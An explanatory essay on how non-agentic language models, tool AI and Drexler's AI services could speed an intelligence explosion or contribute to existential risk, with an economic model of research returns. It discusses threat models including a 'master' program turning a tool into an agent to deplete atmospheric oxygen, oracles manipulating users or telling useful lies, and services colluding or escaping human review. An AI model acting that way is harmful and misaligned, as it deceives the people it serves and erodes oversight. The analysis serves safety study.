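# How non-agentic language models could contribute to an intelligence explosion or existential risk

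## Language models, agents and the idea of an intelligence explosion

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large body of writing to predict text. People use it to answer questions, draft documents and write code. An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts them in response to what happens. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, caused by AI helping to build better AI.

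In many accounts of AI catastrophe, the intelligence explosion centres on an agent, a machine with goals of its own that becomes far more capable than people and escapes their control. A less familiar argument is that a non-agentic model, which only answers, predicts or generates, could also speed up AI research or help cause a catastrophe, because the people and programs around it supply the goals and actions it lacks.

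### From prompt to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability distribution:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ … wₙ is the text so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. A program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. It repeats these steps until the response is complete.

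The choice of each next word is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains how a setting called temperature controls this randomness. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting is on" and the model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.8 and "Tuesday" 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the program uses those probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap to about 0.94 and 0.06, while raising it to 2 narrows the gap to about 0.67 and 0.33.

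The probabilities come from training. In the main phase, pre-training, software shows the model a passage, checks the probability it gave the actual next token, and adjusts the network to reduce the penalty −log P(correct token). The penalty is 0.22 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.8, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01.

Predicting text well takes considerable skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, the model needs some ability to multiply. The paper also shows a model finishing a story in which a woman asks her friend to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A good continuation has to account for what both characters want. So a predictor can write fluently about goals and plans for reaching them, whether or not it has goals of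 its own.

Developers can turn such a model into a chatbot with little work. They place it in a program that alternates between the user's text and the model's, and put a script at the top that describes a helpful assistant. They then usually train it further on conversations, rewarding the answers they prefer, in a second phase called post-training.

The process can be called non-agentic because the basic model, as *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes it, is a stateless engine that maps inputs to outputs without persistence, goals or autonomous action. It receives no new information from the world between tokens, and its computation stops when the answer ends. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one state of its environment to another, all else being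 equal. A chess program meets this definition because it prefers winning to losing, but a model that has only learned the distribution of human text has no such preference.

This is less clear after post-training, which Bengio and colleagues think typically gives a model some goal-directedness. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, leave open whether any such agency belongs to the assistant character that the model portrays, with the network as a neutral simulation engine underneath, or whether the network has drives of its own. The label "non-agentic" therefore fits a freshly pre-trained model better than it fits a commercial chatbot.

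### Three things "non-agentic" can mean

People use "non-agentic" for a system that has no goals, one that has no means of acting, or one that does not run without a person. These are separate properties, and the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between agency (the capacity to act purposefully in pursuit of goals), action space (what the system can reach through its tools and permissions) and autonomy (how far it acts without human intervention).

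If a user asks a chatbot for a bakery business plan, the answer will be organised around a goal, with a sales target, ordered steps towards it and a contingency for a rent increase. That goal came from the user's request, and post-training may have added a general tendency towards answers that people like, so it would be wrong to say simply that no goal is involved. But the chatbot cannot sign a lease or order flour, and it stops once the plan is written and gets no information about whether the bakery opened.

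If the same chatbot has an email account and a payment card but works only when its owner starts an exchange and approves each step, it has means of acting but still does not run without a person. If it has neither email nor a card, but a timer requests a revised plan every night and files it in a folder, the system runs unattended but can do nothing with its plans. Foster describes software that keeps a cluster of computers in a set configuration, acting on its own all day by a rule that a developer fixed beforehand. This software has means and independence, but it never works out a course of action for itself, an ability Foster considers distinctive of the new agents.

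A language model's inability to act directly is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system may affect the world through a human who acts on its output. If someone follows a chatbot's plan exactly, the plan takes effect even though the chatbot used no tools.

The distinctions matter because safety arguments often depend on one of them. Bengio and colleagues name three "pillars" of agency: goal-directedness, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and intelligence. They claim that an AI needs all three to cause the loss-of-control disasters they describe, so removing any one would prevent most of them. Even if that is right, the claim does not cover people misusing an AI that stays under control, and the same paper lists weapon design and tailored propaganda among the possible misuses of the non-agentic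 system it proposes.

A workable definition, drawn from all these senses, is that a non-agentic model maps an input to an output and stops, without pursuing a goal across steps or acting on the world by itself. The purest case is an oracle, an AI confined to answering questions.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can.

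In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that if people designed the first machine better than people at designing machines, that machine could design one better than itself. This is because it is no better than the best machine people can design, and it can outdo people at design. By the same reasoning, its successor can also design something better than itself. Chalmers puts this as an induction in which each system AIₙ creates a system AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds its maker by at least a fixed margin δ, and enough such steps lead from slightly above human level to far above it.

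Good described machines designing their successors, not programs rewriting themselves. He wrote that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". The usual modern name for this process, recursive self-improvement, is therefore a little misleading. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that "self" in this phrase means only that the process feeds back into itself, whoever or whatever carries out the steps.

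Chalmers assumes that a system will use its capacity to build better systems unless something prevents it, and he counts disinclination among the things that might. A machine that designs only on request has no inclination either way, but the engineers who make the requests do want better systems. As long as they keep asking for designs and building the ones they get, the argument holds even if the machine has no goals.

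It is much more exposed at another point. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis, the assumption that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Intelligence may have an upper limit. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish: Chalmers imagines a 10% gain that yields 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Multiply those gains out and the whole endless series comes to about 21%, which nobody would call an explosion. Good's reasoning cannot settle which pattern holds, because that is an empirical matter. (Good's own forecast, an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, did not come true.)

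Chalmers also put the argument in a weaker form that is easier to apply to language models. He says it requires only one capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming ability, and other abilities that rise with it, rather than intelligence in general. A system could then start a loop of self-improvement by being good at the right kind of work, even if it had large gaps elsewhere.

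### The delegation argument for language models

Good began with a machine that outperforms every person at everything. In his scenario, humans do all AI research until such a machine arrives, and then the machine does all of it. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *AIs accelerating AI research*, found this too all-or-nothing. She instead starts with models that can do only a little of the research.

Researchers hand a small part of their work to an existing language model, such as writing code, suggesting experiments or finding bugs. This makes the next model somewhat quicker to build. The next model can handle harder tasks, so researchers hand over more, and the model after that arrives even sooner. If the cycle runs long enough without an obstacle, AI systems end up doing all the work. Much of the acceleration may happen before that point, and before any single superintelligence exists.

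In 2010 Chalmers allowed that a self-improvement loop could in principle start with a system below human level, but doubted that any such system could improve on itself. The delegation argument avoids this problem because no model needs to be able to do so alone. Instead, a research group improves AI with the help of its models, and the group provides the goals, the judgement and the access to computers.

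Cotra's evidence in 2023 was anecdotal. One researcher she knew put off coding tasks for six hours because ChatGPT was down. The premises have since become easier to defend. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, argues that a great deal of AI research is software engineering, and that models have reached high levels of human competence at it. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) concludes that AI now automates a major component of AI research and speeds up the people who do it. Genewein and colleagues judge that weak loops that still involve people are arguably already running. Their examples include automated searches for better network designs and AI help with chip design, neither of which requires an AI with its own goals.

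None of this shows that the loop will produce an intelligence explosion. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the loop into steps that each need their own evidence: someone must confirm that a proposed improvement is real, someone must implement it, and the improvement must matter for later research. Faster coding does not make an experiment finish sooner or a chip factory run faster. If models did half of a project's work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, the project would go only twice as fast. If models did nine tenths, it would go ten times as fast. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on the work that nobody has yet managed to delegate, and people disagree about whether that part will keep shrinking. Opinions varied widely at a July 2025 workshop of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *When AI Builds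 AI* reports that some observers expect rapid acceleration and weaker human control, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Two routes to catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki divide it into three endpoints: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even while people stay alive and prosperous.

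A non-agentic model could contribute to existential risk through an intelligence explosion. The model would do no harm itself, but it would speed up research that produces systems that people cannot control or that give a few people overwhelming power. Those later systems may well be agents. The explosion would be dangerous because people would have little time to learn to control each new system before the next one arrived. It need not end in catastrophe, and Good even thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

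The other route is direct use of the model, which requires no intelligence explosion. Someone could follow a model's instructions for making a weapon, or governments and companies could come to rely on AI advice so heavily that they can no longer decide without it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that human misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy, but they set a high bar for calling such harm existential. A terrible attack or a financial collapse leaves many people alive and able to rebuild. Evidence that a model could help a poisoner is therefore far from enough to show that it could help end humanity. The argument must also explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

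### Agents in late 2026

Developers now train the leading models to work as agents and sell them for that purpose. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes its then newest model for filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the model works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that when its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, OpenAI advertised its score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Genewein and colleagues write that the later phases of training, often built on artificial tasks with rewards, have begun to match and overtake pre-training in computing power.

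Models that only answer questions remain relevant because agents are built on language models, and it is unclear how much of the present acceleration comes from agency. When an agent writes and fixes a program, part of the gain comes from running the code, reading the error and trying again, and part comes from the underlying model's existing knowledge of programming. If most of the gain came from that knowledge, researchers could keep much of their speed by copying a chatbot's code into place by hand.

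Whether non-agentic models can be dangerous affects how much a ban on agents would achieve. Some safety proposals rely on not building agents, starting with "tool AI", which informs a person and leaves the decision to them. A ban would have to cover more than the models, because even a plain text predictor can serve as an agent once it has a scaffold, meaning ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools. A ban also would not stop a person who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon and then carries out the steps alone.

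## Two proposals for powerful AI without agents: Karnofsky's tool and Drexler's services

The idea of "tool AI" goes back to 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) as a possible recipient of donations. The institute was working on "Friendly AI", a powerful agent with goals that would be safe for humanity, and Karnofsky suspected that there was an easier way. He debated this in a call and six weeks of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who defended the institute's work (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation*). In 2012 Karnofsky published a fuller version of his argument as one of several objections to the institute. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces it.

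### Google Maps as a model for AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. Given a start and a destination, the program scores routes on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore the advice. The program is far better than Karnofsky at planning routes, but it does not drive the car, and it has no goal that tricking the driver would advance.

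He thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle intellectual tasks of every kind, could work in the same way. In the emails he sketched such a program in a few lines of code, which amount to this formula:

a* = argmax U(f(a, D)), over all actions a in A

Here A is a list of possible actions, D is a fixed body of data, and f predicts what would happen if someone took action a. U is a scoring rule that the program builds from the user's request, and a* is the action whose predicted outcome scores highest. Suppose a user wants to reach the airport quickly. If f predicts 35 minutes by motorway and 50 by the coast road, U gives the shorter time a higher score, so a* is taking the motorway. A tool and an agent can run identical code up to this point, but the tool then prints a* with an explanation, while the agent carries it out.

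Because calculating and acting are separate steps, Karnofsky argued, a programmer can write the first and leave out the second. Such a program might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception from it. The person reading the output would decide what to do, and could look at the likely side effects and the runners-up before deciding. He contrasted this with the institute's picture of an oracle as an agent locked in a box, with goals of its own that people would have to hold in check. (Yoshua Bengio's much later proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI" rests on a similar hope.)

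Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. If the tool needs more data, it can print a request and a reason, and a person can decide whether to collect the data. Developers who want a better tool can put the current one through a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces another tool. Karnofsky also argued that anyone who launches an agent to get ahead of rivals is already ignoring common sense about safety, and so would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendly AI.

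Karnofsky's argument for tools as the safe option shows at most that some person stays in control, and that person could still misuse the tool. In the emails he conceded that it would be "enormously dangerous", since it would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted. An unscrupulous owner could ask it for superweapons. Karnofsky guessed that the first reckless person to switch one on would probably win control of the world, whether or not the tool improved itself, so a tool could lead to existential catastrophe without any AI agent being involved.

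Tallinn pointed out that replacing even that person would take little work. A simple "master" program could repeatedly query the tool for the data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then send it. Karnofsky thought that this would probably work, but that no reasonable person would be tempted to connect such a program.

### Yudkowsky's reply: plans that nobody can check

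Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute and its best-known researcher, answered Karnofsky in 2012, partly by defending the institute. He argued that building a safe tool would take nearly the same skills as building a safe agent, because both need a model of the world and a way of working out what the user means. That may well be true, but one design could still be safer than the other. He also thought it unfair to blame the institute for not discussing tools, since eminent AI researchers had suggested many different solutions and tool AI had not been the obvious one to them.

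Yudkowsky's technical objections began with the search for a plan. Karnofsky's code examines every action in A, which no program can do for any sizable problem. Even route planners avoid checking every route, and some give up the guarantee of finding the best one so that they can run faster. His example was the Rubik's Cube. It took researchers about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and about another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could outdo people at problems like this would have to do original research and write new programs, so Karnofsky's code leaves out most of the difficulty. The resulting plan will also depend on what the search finds easily, not just on the score.

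Somebody also has to understand the plan. A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for it is a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky imagined asking a tool for a cancer cure and getting back a DNA sequence, with the claim that the resulting protein would work. People in 2012 could not verify how the protein would fold, let alone what it would do inside a patient. They could refuse the treatment, but would have no good grounds for deciding either way.

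This is the reply's strongest objection to Karnofsky's proposal, because the proposal relied on the person reading the output to keep it safe. If a search finds a plan that meets the request but also does great harm, leaving out the "carry it out" step only changes who does the harm. This can happen even if the machine has no hostile goal. A search for a sequence that shrinks tumours may select one that also destroys the liver, unless someone thought to include liver damage in the score.

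The problem is more serious for some kinds of plan than for others. A program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however hard the proof was to find, and software can now predict the folded shapes of many proteins. Plans that have to work in a body, an economy or a war are much harder to check, because the only full test is to try them.

Yudkowsky thought that an obvious fix, requiring plans that the user can understand, would create a new problem, because the program would then choose its words for their effect on the reader. He borrowed an example from a forum commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone without any spending on treatment. Rewarding good outcomes instead of accurate statements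 would not help, because the program could then score well by telling a useful lie.

Defenders of tool AI replied that this requires a program designed to take into account how people will react to its answers. A designer could keep the choice of answer separate from the choice of wording. That seems right for simple cases but harder to guarantee for a general predictor, which may have to predict its own answers. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists related problems with oracles, including responses that manipulate users into asking easy, useless questions.

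Yudkowsky also denied that most software only offers suggestions, as Google Maps does. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without a person approving each change, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that offer suggestions because they see the suggestions.

### Karnofsky's rejoinder

Karnofsky accepted that a powerful program might work in ways no person could follow, but he did not think users needed to follow them. Google Maps, for example, shows users which route it recommends and roughly why, although they would learn little from a printout of its calculations. Software developers had often built interfaces like this and then improved their programs by using them. Karnofsky considered this approach both safer and faster than trying to prove a design safe before running it, and asked why general AI should be different.

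Yudkowsky answered that most AI programs are already hard to interpret. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 algorithms, so even its makers would struggle to say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that the makers did have good ways of inspecting it. He asked for detailed examples of existing software where the tool approach had failed.

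A harder problem for interfaces is deciding which effects of an action to show, since every action has too many to list. Yudkowsky described two plans for rescuing a grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program with no information about the value people place on music might leave this out of its summary. The tool therefore needs a good model of human values just to report the effects that matter, and building that model was much of the work Karnofsky had hoped to avoid. Language models have eased this worry somewhat, since they learn a great deal about what people value from human writing.

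The exchange ended without agreement on whether an interface can keep a person properly informed about plans far beyond human ability, or whether general AI would grow out of ordinary software development. Karnofsky attributed the disagreement to differing intuitions about a technology whose details nobody yet knew, and saw no clear way to resolve it.

Later developments have counted against both sides. Language models became very capable without anyone writing an overall goal into their code, much as Karnofsky expected, but they lack the structure his argument relied on. A chatbot generates a recommended plan token by token, without first computing a scored list of options that a programmer could display. If the user asks for reasons, it generates those in the same way. The reasons may be useful, but they don't record the calculation the way Karnofsky's printed scores would have.

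### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, took a different approach in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report starts from the way engineers make AI systems, through research and development that consists of many separate tasks. Most AI systems also perform tasks for somebody, and Drexler calls these services. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over the tasks of AI research too. The end point would be "comprehensive AI services", a pool of systems that can together do almost anything, including building a new system for a task that none of them can yet do.

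That last ability fills the role that other writers give to a single general intelligence. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler calls the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He thought that AI was already developing this way and would be safer if it continued to.

Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and psychology, but each job would still consist of turning one text into another, which requires no long-term plan. Drexler also separates learning from competence. Engineers can train a system, test it and release a fixed version that doesn't learn during use.

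Some of the services would be agents with limited tasks, such as driving a car, so the proposal covers more than non-agentic models. Drexler claims that improving AI does not require an agent that has open-ended goals and rewrites itself.

### One round of improvement

Drexler says the tasks of AI research include benchmark development, the search for better network designs, training methods, chip design, testing and monitoring.

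Suppose engineers want a better program for designing neural networks. They set the aim and define the range of designs to consider. One service writes test problems. The current design program proposes a thousand networks, and another service suggests ways of training them. A testing service trains small versions, runs them on the problems and discards the poor ones. The engineers examine the best design, train it at full size and look for faults. If the resulting program proposes better networks than the current one, they replace the current one with it and use it in the next round.

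The collection of programs improved as a whole in this round, including its ability to make further improvements, which is all Good's argument requires. No program rewrote itself or needed a goal beyond its own task.

By 2019 parts of such a round existed. Drexler pointed to experiments from 2017 in which software searched for better network designs, better rules for adjusting a network during training, and better training settings. People still had to define what the software searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. The experiments showed that machines could do some of the tasks. To get from some to all, he offered a deduction. Advances in AI will let machines take over and speed up all human tasks; the parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks; therefore machines will take over and speed up those too. This is valid,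 but the first premise assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute. (Drexler does introduce it with the words "by hypothesis".)

The deduction also does not show how fast the process would go. Suppose a round takes ten weeks, eight of machine work and two of human decisions, and each round cuts the machine work of the next by a fifth. Successive rounds take 10, 8.4 and 7.1 weeks, but never less than the two weeks needed for human decisions. If those decisions took no time, any number of rounds would in theory fit into 40 weeks, but in practice experiments take time too.

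Drexler would reduce the human delay by taking most people out of the inner loop. He argues that basic research on better algorithms could be fast and safe with relatively little human guidance, provided that people are careful about the applications they build with the results.

### Would services stay services?

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written by someone who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, treats his ideas as important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. One common objection is that integrated agents would outcompete services. It takes time to pass work between services and to wait for a person to approve it. A single agent with all the relevant information can act at once, which matters in trading or in a battle. Someone who simply wants more money might also prefer an agent that goes and earns it. Gwern thinks such advantages create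 a general economic pressure to turn tools into agents.

Drexler partly agrees, and expects armies and companies to hand over fast tactical decisions to AI. He sees little incentive for them to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people have time to evaluate advice. He also argues that a single agent with every research skill would be harder to build and no better at the work.

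Language models have weakened that last argument. One model can translate, write code and summarise contracts, so a broad range of abilities did not require many specialised systems. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that this had significantly, though not decisively, undercut his case, and that developers seemed likely to build general agents despite the alternatives. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is worth more than an equally capable organisation of narrower systems. He may be right, but developers have built and sold agents anyway.

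The other main objection is that a set of services might behave as an agent even if none of them is one. For example, a company might connect a sales forecaster, a program that writes advertisements and a program that orders inventory. Every night it could feed in the day's sales figures and keep whatever changes raised revenue. Each program would do a limited job, but together they would pursue revenue from one night to the next, as an agent would.

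Drexler replies that a system of rational agents need not act like a single rational agent. Two rival shops, for example, may each pursue profit, but the pair has no common goal. As critics pointed out, this does not show that every collection of agents will lack one. Drexler himself lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a topic for further study, and accepts that evolutionary pressures might produce strategic behaviour in systems that nobody designed as agents.

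Drexler's practical remedy is to keep services distinct and have some criticise others' proposals, under conditions that make collusion difficult. In the company example, though, no services colluded. The company wanted the nightly feedback, and a critic would help only if somebody had told it to look for problems other than falling revenue.

### Safety without speed, and speed without agents

Karnofsky treats the lack of agency as a reason to expect safety. Drexler also thinks that avoiding self-modifying agents removes some dangers, but he argues that an intelligence explosion could come sooner without them. He considers automating research "the most direct path" to one and self-transforming agents an unnecessary complication.

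A person could accept both proposals, but Drexler's weakens the safeguard in Karnofsky's, which is a person who reads each result and can decline to act on it. In Drexler's fast inner loop, services pass their results to other services while people guide and monitor from outside. As the tools improve one another more quickly, people will read a smaller share of the results. More of the results will also be the kind Yudkowsky worried about, which nobody could check even with time to read them.

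Karnofsky recognized that AI could advance quickly without agency. He told Tallinn in 2011 that a superhuman predictor might appear practically overnight, just as computers became superhuman at arithmetic soon after people worked out how to make them calculate. But he pictured human programmers making this advance in a single leap. Tallinn expected developers to use early versions of an AI to help build later ones, much as programmers use a compiler to compile its own next version. Karnofsky did not object to that, so long as people considered each suggestion before adopting it. Drexler showed how such help could add up to a self-reinforcing process, and how human review might become the slowest part of it.

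Karnofsky and Drexler largely agree about misuse. Drexler thinks the problem of what advanced AI might choose to do is relatively tractable, and that his model draws attention to what people might choose to do with it. The risks he lists include services that empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent. He also notes that an organisation can pursue power and resources through services that have no such aims themselves. In both proposals, most of the dangerous goals belong to people, but Drexler's version would give everyone else less time to respond.

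### An explosion spread over many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take the idea of a distributed explosion much further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They reject the picture of a single machine that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence, and argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let people build on existing knowledge without rediscovering it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions.

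Their experimental evidence is about single models. In earlier work, members of the team studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and found that these steps often read like a debate between several points of view. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, the models did better on hard problems. Similar patterns also increased when training rewarded models only for accuracy. These results support the claim that argument helps reasoning, but they are weak evidence for what a society of a trillion agents would do.

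The essay only partly supports the case that AI could be dangerous without agents. Like Drexler, Evans and colleagues describe intelligence as growing in a system that no single mind controls. But the AIs in their system are agents that can copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results, whereas Drexler preferred stable systems with bounded jobs. Evans and colleagues' claim that the explosion "is already here" is much weaker than it sounds, because they use "intelligence explosion" loosely enough to cover the invention of writing and don't estimate how fast AI would improve AI.

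They put their trust in institutions. Just as a court has fixed roles for judge, attorney and jury, a society of agents would need roles and rules, with some AI systems auditing others and people remaining in the loop. One of their own examples suggests that keeping people in the loop may guarantee little. A Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system worked with it every day but, they write, did not understand its macroeconomic function.

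## A mathematical model of AI speeding up its own research

Chalmers left open whether each improvement in AI would make the next one easier or harder to find. Economists face a similar question about technology in general, because discoveries help later researchers but also use up the easy ideas. Eth and Davidson (2025) used this economic reasoning in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to work out whether AI research could keep speeding itself up.

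In the model, AI can do every task in AI research as well as the human staff, and the stock of computer chips stops growing. Further progress then has to come from software, which includes network designs, training methods, data and scaffolds. If progress still keeps getting faster, the result is a "software intelligence explosion". This would be especially abrupt because it would not have to wait for new chip factories.

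### The research equation

The underlying equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. The philosopher Toby Ord gives it in this form (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*):

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of work it does with a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that measures how productive that labour is.

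The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. With λ = 0.8, twice as many researchers make only 1.74 times as much progress. The exponent β is positive and reflects how quickly good ideas run out. If β = 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every month, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. A higher β makes the slowdown worse.

A fixed team of people therefore cannot keep up even a constant percentage growth. AI researchers can, in principle, because better software increases their number. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power C times the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives:

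dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, this rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The condition for runaway growth is therefore λ > β, which means that the extra labour from better software outweighs the growing difficulty of improving it further.

Eth and Davidson express the condition using r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the notation above, r = λ/β. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, Eth and Davidson's r is 2 and Ord's is 1.5. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but their values are otherwise not comparable. Below, r always means λ/β.

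The threshold is reached when two rates balance, so it does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow.

### A fizzle and an explosion

Eth and Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

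In the first case, each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but the work grows faster, so progress fizzles. (In the equation, with λ = 1, this means β = 1.58 and r = 0.63.)

In the second case, each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes three papers and one and a half months, and the third takes just over a month. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty (β = 0.58, r = 1.71). The doubling times (2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + …) add up to eight months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency, though real progress would hit some physical limit first.

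Progress can be fast even if it fizzles. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, starting from AI that can already do all AI research. Eth and Davidson think leading systems were already improving at very roughly this pace in 2025, when growth in hardware is included.

### What the returns might be

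To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on figures from the research group Epoch AI. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch used the number of people publishing relevant papers to approximate research effort, and its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

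Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. They first raise them to a range of roughly 1 to 4, because efficiency leaves out some progress, such as better scaffolds and entirely new abilities. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year, which would not be the case in a software-only explosion. They reluctantly put the probability of an explosion under their conditions at 30% to 60%.

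These numbers show little more than that an explosion is possible. The adjustments are about as large as the estimates, and the threshold lies near the middle of the final range on a logarithmic scale. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also found ranges that straddle 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and they consider the measures of both effort and progress very imperfect. One reason, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, is that few areas of software have detailed records of progress over time. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and a co-author later estimated the size and speed of an explosion, but they called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

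### Labour without goals

The labour term, L, measures research work regardless of who or what does it, and the equation has no term for goals. The design and testing programs in Drexler's scheme would therefore add to L, just as an agent would.

The step L = CA is more demanding because labour rises in proportion to software efficiency only if AI does all the work. Eth and Davidson assume systems that can handle the whole development cycle independently. A chatbot that waits for a researcher to ask a question, run the code and choose the next experiment does not meet that condition. The AI must be able to keep working without a person, which is different from having goals of its own. The equation cannot show whether a system could do open-ended research unattended without becoming goal-directed.

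### When people have to direct or check the work

Suppose that people must do a share h of the work at their old pace, and that AI does the rest s times as fast. The total speed-up is:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its share a hundred times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast, which is close to the limit of ten that applies even if AI does its share instantly.

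Eth and Davidson point out that if AI took over 95% of research tasks, the human researchers could all move to the remaining 5%, which would then get twenty times as much effort. The limit on effective labour in the equation therefore rises as people hand over more of the work, and the loop can keep accelerating for as long as they do. But if people keep a tenth of the work for themselves, effective labour stops at ten times the human level. Growth then slows as ideas get harder to find, as it would for a larger human team.

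Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, and would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion without changing the basic shape of the curve. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice and fix a problem.

### Why the length of each round matters

The research equation treats improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design a change, train or modify a system, test it and deploy it before it can help with the next change. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. It can be seconds for a program that rewrites its own scaffold, months for pre-training a new model, and decades for a new way of making chips.

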